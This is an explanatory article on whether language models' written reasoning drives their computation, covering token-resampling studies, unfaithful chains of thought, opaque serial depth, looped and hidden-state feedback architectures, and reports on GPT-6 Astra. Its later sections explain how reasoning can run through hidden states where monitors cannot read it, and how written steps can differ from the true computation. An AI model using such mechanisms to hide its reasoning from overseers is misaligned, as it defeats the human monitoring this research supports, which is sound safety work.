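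The calculation is infeasible at realistic sizes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048 positions give 50,000^2,048 full windows, or about 10^9,623. Most of these are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that the number of meaningful contexts is much smaller, because only a few words can sensibly follow any given text. Even if only ten tokens could follow any given text, there would still be about 5 × 10^2,051 windows.

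Ordinary computers have finite memory too, so questions about them are also decidable in this sense, but that is of little help to program analysts, who rely on the structure of the code. For a language model, the comparable structure would have to be in the weights or in the text it writes.

### Single tokens that change the answer

If written tokens act as jumps, replacing one should sometimes change the course of the text after it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested this on a version of GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced. They first had the model answer a question by greedy decoding. At every token of the answer, they took up to ten alternatives that the model gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. For each alternative, they generated 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. Each question took about a million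 tokens, so they tested only about 30 questions per task.

This gave them the probability of each possible final answer at each point in the text. They then used a statistical model to look for change points, where these probabilities shift abruptly.

| Task | Responses with a change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
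| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% |
| Mathematics with free answers | 27% |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% |
| Following a coin through a series of flips | 0% |

In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on a certain date before answering the rest of the question. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer. Some change points occurred at less obvious places, such as an opening bracket before a detail the answer didn't need.

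Unlikely alternatives also matter, because their chances add up over many tokens. If each of 100 tokens has a 1.5 per cent chance of diverting the text, the chance that none of them does is only 22 per cent. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would finish a response without sampling a token that substantially changed the likely outcome. The average for each of the seven tasks was between 13 and 33 per cent.

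These results show that one token can redirect a text, but not whether it changes the procedure or only the procedure's input. Replacing "Robin" with "Mia" may only give the same procedure a different name to work with, like changing s in the summing example. The bracket is more likely to have changed the procedure, but the experiment measured only final answers, not the steps that led to them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This evidence complicates a suggestion by Bigelow and colleagues that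 language models may decide what to say as they go along, whereas people usually have some plan before they speak.

The planned word persists over several tokens, and changing it changes the text between the line break and the rhyme. It is in the activations at the line break, which later positions can read through the cache, but it doesn't appear in the text until the end of the line. It is still more like a destination than a program counter, because it affects which word the line ends on and doesn't record how far the model has got.

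### Sentences that change the procedure

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, give a better test because their text describes its own procedure. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The study used one correct and one incorrect response to each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences. A language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt.

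To measure a sentence's importance, researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the final answers in the two groups, using only those continuations from the second group whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that gave recalled facts or calculations.

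An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gives a different ranking, in which calculations matter most. The two results are compatible. In a program, the result depends on the arithmetic inside a block, but that arithmetic runs whenever a branch selects the block. Similarly, once the model has written a plan, most continuations may contain the same calculations, so resampling one of them changes little.

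One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply in the thirteenth, when the model started to convert the number to decimal. It calculated 419,430, found that this takes 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, checked its work and settled on 19. The thirteenth sentence changed which calculation the model did next, like changing i in the summing example. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

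Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads, mostly in later layers, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, usually ones containing planning, checking or expressions of doubt. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen ones. In another test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 responses, but weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20.

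This is the best evidence here that text from a general-purpose model can direct its later computation. However, it comes mainly from 20 responses by one model, on problems chosen because the model solves them only some of the time, which makes turning points more likely. The researchers call the work preliminary and note that blocking attention puts the network in a condition it never encountered in training. A prompt can also change which sentences matter. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to reasoning about imaginary worlds where familiar facts are false. At first, the important sentences were mostly those that recalled facts or expressed doubt. When the prompt made the model begin by acknowledging the false premises, sentences that planned or calculated became more important.

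### A state machine in a small transformer

Small models allow a more exact test. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 on tasks like the one with five cups. One task has 60 possible arrangements and 60 possible shuffles. The model reads a list of shuffles, then writes the arrangement that results after each one. Each correct arrangement depends only on the previous arrangement and the current shuffle, so the written arrangement is a natural state variable.

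To find out how the network makes this update, the researchers used activation patching, with values from a run that had a different correct next arrangement. The parts that mattered most were the first MLP, at the position of the current shuffle, and the last few MLPs, at the position of the latest written arrangement. The last MLP alone accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the correct arrangement's score.

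An arrangement and a shuffle can be combined in 3,600 ways, 60 of which lead to any given result. Zhang and colleagues could match each of 90 per cent of the neurons in the last MLP to a particular result. Combinations activated nearly the same neurons if they had the same result, and almost entirely different ones if they did not. The network had therefore learned something close to a table of transitions between states.

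They then put false arrangements in the text. When the false arrangement came before the latest one, the model still predicted the next arrangement almost perfectly. When the latest arrangement was false, accuracy fell to 0.017, the score expected from random guessing among 60 arrangements. The model evidently relies on the latest written state, but this accuracy alone doesn't show that it moved correctly from the false state to its successor. A model that did so would score zero, because a shuffle never takes two different arrangements to the same result. The patching results are better evidence that changing the state redirects the next step, because they measured how far the prediction moved towards a specific alternative.

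The learned procedure isn't a true loop either. Zhang and colleagues trained a version on lists of up to 20 shuffles. It was 99 per cent accurate at that length, 53 per cent accurate at 23 shuffles, and never correct at 30. A program that applied the same update on every pass would work at any length. An older recurrent network, which does have such a loop, made no errors on the longer lists.

### Written steps that don't drive the answer

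Someone who reads a model's chain of thought as a program listing can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Bogdan and colleagues cite studies in which researchers deleted or rewrote many of the sentences with little effect on accuracy, and others in which the written reasoning was not faithful to the model's internal reasoning. Li and colleagues mention that showing a model worked examples with incorrect reasoning can still improve its answers, which also suggests that the content of the steps isn't always essential.

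However, resampling the text can miss steps that the answer depends on. GPT-3.5's responses to the coin-flip task had no change points, but the answer may still have depended on the written steps if nearly every continuation contained the same correct ones. To test whether the answer depends on a step, an analyst has to change the step's content and keep the changed version in the text.

Zhang and colleagues did this with the cup-like task and found that training can break the link between one written step and the next. In one experiment, they left some arrangements out of the training texts. The activations at the latest position then contained the next three arrangements, so the model was computing arrangements before it wrote them.

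In another experiment, they trained the model on texts in which the latest arrangement was false. Accuracy on such texts rose from 0.017 to 0.896. Simple classifiers trained on the activations at the position of the false token could recover the true previous arrangement in every layer up to the last MLP. The researchers suggest that the model uses attention to retrieve it from what it computed at the previous position. If so, the true state passes from step to step through the KV cache, while the text shows a different one. Editing the written arrangement to redirect this model would usually not change the next step.

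## How much computation runs between tokens

An ordinary transformer can't carry a chain of reasoning much further than one forward pass without writing a token. Readers may be able to follow the reasoning through these tokens, but the text can differ from what the model computes, as it did when Zhang and colleagues trained on false arrangements. Researchers have recently begun to measure how long a chain of reasoning can run between tokens. Some new architectures allow much longer chains by feeding hidden state back into the network.

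### Counting the longest chain

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no interpretable intermediate step. In an ordinary language model, the interpretable steps are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, however much text the model writes. The KV cache doesn't increase it, because a path through the cache can only lead to higher layers.

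Measuring depth requires a rule for what counts as a single operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log2 n steps, rounded up.

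Their worked example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add the products | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons instead of four, each sum would take ten steps instead of two, and the total would be 25. Making the network 256 times as wide would therefore make it less than three times as deep.

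Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any long computation. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so researchers write down a circuit that computes the function and calculate its depth, which gives an upper bound on the network's depth.

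That bound can be far too high. The small MLP has only one input, so its output is a piecewise linear function of one number. The rules allow any such function as a single gate, so the MLP's true depth is 1, not 9. This shortcut doesn't work for a network with many inputs, but a large network could have other shortcuts that nobody has found.

### Wide models and shallow circuits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length:

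| Model | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has roughly 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds 8 to the bound for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

Software can also calculate a bound on the length of the chain of sequential steps in seconds, though its results are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand. It gives a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers, and its experts run in parallel, so they add many weights without lengthening the chain.

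In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One of these gates can calculate ReLU(w1·a1 + w2·a2), where w1 and w2 are fixed weights, in one step, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates need three. This change reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

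For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and text length S, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With GPT-3's 96 layers, width of 12,288 and text length of 2,048, this is

96 · (4 · 14 + 11 + 17) = 96 · 84 = 8,064

Doubling the width would roughly quadruple the number of weights but add only 384 to the depth, or less than 5 per cent. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

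Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open-weight models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. They found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000.

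### What the depth leaves out

A long chain of steps can do very little. Twice per layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, and each round of rescaling adds 100 to the depth. Over 61 layers this adds 12,200, most of the model's total depth. But the rescaling uses no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure a flaw in their measure. Without these steps, the longest remaining path is 25 per cent shorter.

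A loop in the code can add very little depth. A program that adds up 1,000 numbers one at a time runs its loop 1,000 times, but a circuit that adds them in pairs needs only ten steps. Similarly, Mamba, an architecture that updates a hidden state at every token, usually runs one token at a time, but an equivalent parallel calculation needs only a logarithmic number of extra steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign Mamba models only moderately more depth than comparable transformers.

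The result also depends on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues accept tokens whose meanings the model first learned by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. They don't allow later training to add new symbols without such meanings, or to make the model use the tokens to encode another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the measure, even if it makes the written reasoning garbled or misleading. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text.

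A deep model doesn't necessarily use all of its depth. In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, models didn't use more of their layers on questions that required more steps.

### Ability without written reasoning

Another approach is to test what a model can do when it has to answer immediately. Sheffield and colleagues cite *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that models can complete without a chain of thought in 50% of attempts. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three minutes, with a confidence interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

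The same tests were too easy to give a reliable estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, which scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks put its horizon at 2.5 hours, but adding ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks, and assuming Astra would fail them all, reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Its results were also uneven. It answered every question correctly on a test of following up to ten lookups in a chain, but solved only 15 per cent of the KenKen number puzzles.

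The time a person takes on a task is a poor guide to its serial depth for a model, because a person may spend several minutes searching for a fact that a model retrieves in one step. A model can also consider many possibilities at once within a pass. These scores therefore measure what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps, but not how many operations it ran in sequence.

Sheffield and colleagues also note that there is no standard way to get a model's best performance on such tests. A model may not use its full ability when it answers without written steps, but training it to answer this way could give it new abilities.

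### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Geiping and colleagues built a well-known example, Huginn, in 2025. In simplified form, its forward pass is:

```
e = early_layers(text)
s = random_numbers()
repeat k times:
    s = looped_layers(s, e)
scores = late_layers(s)
```

The hidden state `s` goes back into the same layers at the same token positions, along with the output `e` of the early layers. If the loop covers the whole forward pass, k repetitions multiply the depth by k. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a looped model need not be deeper than existing ones, since two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120.

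If the number of repetitions, k, is fixed in advance, an analyst can write them out as straight-line code. But Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that some looped models have a learned exit gate that determines when to stop. In these models, k depends on values that the network computes, so the forward pass contains a conditional jump. If k has an upper limit, an analyst can still unroll the loop to that limit and use a flag to ignore any repetitions after the exit.

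Looping lets a model with few weights do more computation. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a recurrent model with 3.5 billion parameters that was competitive with ordinary models with tens of billions. Commercial developers also use looping. According to Xiong and colleagues, Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times per token.

Whether looping saves computation depends on the comparison. Kahn (2026), in a Fortune article, reports that studies have found computation savings of 50 to 90 per cent for the same performance. But *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that looped models tend to need substantially more training compute than comparable ordinary ones, and cites a recurrent model that used about as much training compute as an ordinary model ten times its size. Running one layer three times takes as many operations as running three different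 layers once, so looping by itself reduces the number of weights but not the number of operations. It saves operations only if the looped model can match a larger one.

The way a looped model uses its cache can greatly increase the depth of its computation. Suppose it makes ten passes per token but keeps only five sets of keys and values, so that pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored. At the next token, pass 1 reads what pass 6 stored at the previous token. Information can therefore go through five passes at each token before returning to pass 1 at the next. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 5,000 passes long, although no token received more than ten.

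Geiping and colleagues proposed a design with this kind of sharing. Sheffield and colleagues say it would make the opaque depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Information would pass through the cache instead of the written tokens, so the tokens wouldn't interrupt the chain of computation. A limit on loops per token therefore limits the opaque depth only if later passes on one token can't feed into earlier passes on the tokens after it.

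### Passing hidden state to the next token

In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed a more direct way to extend the chain, called continuous chain of thought, or COCONUT. At each reasoning step, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the first layer as the next input instead of producing a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiply the depth of one forward pass by the number of these steps, assuming that nobody can interpret the states in between.

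The advantage of reasoning in hidden states is that they can carry much more information than tokens. But *Solve the Loop* describes models that reason this way as fragile and difficult to train.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token and feed back the hidden state alongside it. The next input is

(W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e)

where h is the last layer's state at the previous position and e is the embedding of the token that the model has just written. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each entry of the transformed hidden state enters the next pass.

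Wang and colleagues say that the full-bandwidth transformer adds no asymptotic serial depth when it generates text, while Sheffield and colleagues treat the design as a large increase in opaque depth. The two groups are measuring different things. An ordinary transformer already needs T sequential forward passes to generate T tokens, but information from the top of one pass reaches the bottom of the next only through a written token. The full-bandwidth transformer runs the same number of passes but adds a second route for that information, which avoids the tokens.

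The second route makes training harder because each position also needs the final state of the one before it, so the positions can't all be processed at once as in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues approximate these states by running the network over the whole text two or three times. Each pass uses the hidden states from the previous pass, shifted by one position. They use ordinary training most of the way and add the extra passes only towards the end.

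A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes in 3 per cent of the training batches fixed this, and the model's prediction error then stayed flat over 30 rounds of feedback. After three passes over a text, further passes hardly changed the model's hidden states. This suggests that the model relied mostly on chains about three passes long when reading that text, although the architecture allows much longer ones.

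Wang and colleagues tested models with a billion parameters. According to their abstract, these models matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, with less than 1 per cent more computation per generated token. The models also often produced shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they kept some intermediate results in the hidden state instead of the text.

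Xiong and colleagues tested in two models which layer's output is best to feed back. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one and the eighth of ten in the other. The last layer's output may retain less of the intermediate computation because it has to predict the next token. They therefore designed attention latent feedback, which lets every attention and MLP layer read a learned weighted mix of the previous position's outputs from layers at the same depth or deeper. The final hidden state also enters the next token's embedding.

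In a model with four billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent, with about 1.1 per cent more computation during generation. It also outperformed the full-bandwidth transformer at all three model sizes tested. Letting each layer read only its own previous output and those of the next three layers preserved 89 to 94 per cent of the improvement. Even these short links would let the chain grow with the text, because information could move up a few layers at each token and back down at the next.

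The following table applies Sheffield and colleagues' formula to models of GPT-3's size that generate 1,000 tokens or hidden steps. The looped models repeat the whole forward pass ten times per token.

| Design | What returns to an earlier layer | Where it enters | Opaque depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | only the written token | first layer | 8,064 |
| Looped transformer | hidden state | start of the loop, same position | 80,640 |
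| Looped, with the shared cache described above | keys and values from later passes | earlier passes, next position | about 40 million |
| Continuous chain of thought | final hidden state | first layer, next step | about 8 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | final hidden state, plus the token | first layer, next position | about 8 million |
| Attention latent feedback | outputs of many layers, plus the token | same or lower layers, next position | about 8 million |

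These figures are the longest path lengths the designs allow. The small gains reported for the last two designs don't show that either model learned to use paths that long.

### What happens inside the loop

Looped models have fewer weights to study, but the same weights may do different work on each pass. If the work were entirely new every time, an analyst would have to explain each pass separately, but research so far suggests that it often isn't.

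*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the hidden states often approach fixed points, where further passes change almost nothing. A simple example is a loop that halves a number and adds 3. Starting from 0, it gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and after ten passes it is within 0.006 of 6. Running 100 passes instead of ten makes the computation ten times as long but gives nearly the same answer.

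A loop with several layers can have a separate fixed point after each layer, so the state goes through the same cycle on every pass. The study also found that the stages of computation within a cycle often resemble those of an ordinary transformer. Once a model settles into such a cycle, one description can cover all later passes, much as a loop invariant does for a program. The analyst still has to work out what the cycle computes and what happens before the model settles.

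It is less clear whether looped models reason step by step in their hidden states, as models can in a written chain of thought. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports mixed evidence that varies with depth. Recurrent models can learn to combine facts in ways that generalize to new cases, but comparisons with ordinary autoregressive models suggest that the benefit depends on where the extra computation goes, not on looping alone.

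Finding task information in a recurrent model's hidden state doesn't show that the loops computed it. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a recurrent model with 2.3 million parameters on a task where the input could leak information about the reward. Simple classifiers, called probes, scored perfectly when reading task information from the hidden state after each loop. But so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes that saw only the input embedding, so the scores gave no evidence that the loops had computed anything new.

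### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer. Kahn's article in Fortune repeats this as fact, but OpenAI had not published the design and said it would share more details later. Sheffield and colleagues say only that the model may be looped.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the concerns on X. According to Sheffield and colleagues, he said that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, though the article doesn't quote them.

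Pachocki's statement would rule out a very large number of loops per token if every repetition counts toward depth. But it is unclear from the quoted sentence how OpenAI measures depth, or whether the figure covers one token or a whole response. The number of tokens covered would matter if later passes could feed into earlier ones at the next token. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't derive a number from the statement.

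Astra could also be more than twice as deep as the models it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If those models had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra would be three times as deep as the models it replaced.

Looping, or reusing a model's layers, adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would. The model might then need fewer written reasoning steps, which the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compares to the effect of using a larger model. He points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. Some press coverage confused looping with removing the chain of thought. Kahn, for example, wrote that the final answer is the only text a looped model produces.

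Still, increasing the number of loops may be easier than training a model with more layers. Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Astra seems unusually good at working without written steps. In one informal test, models had to follow long chains of simple operations and give only the final result. Astra managed chains about three times as long as the other OpenAI models, even on versions designed to prevent statistical shortcuts. Sheffield and colleagues also report that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. They say the cause is unclear, but greater depth could be a significant part of it. Better training could also help a model do more within the same depth, so neither result establishes that Astra is looped.
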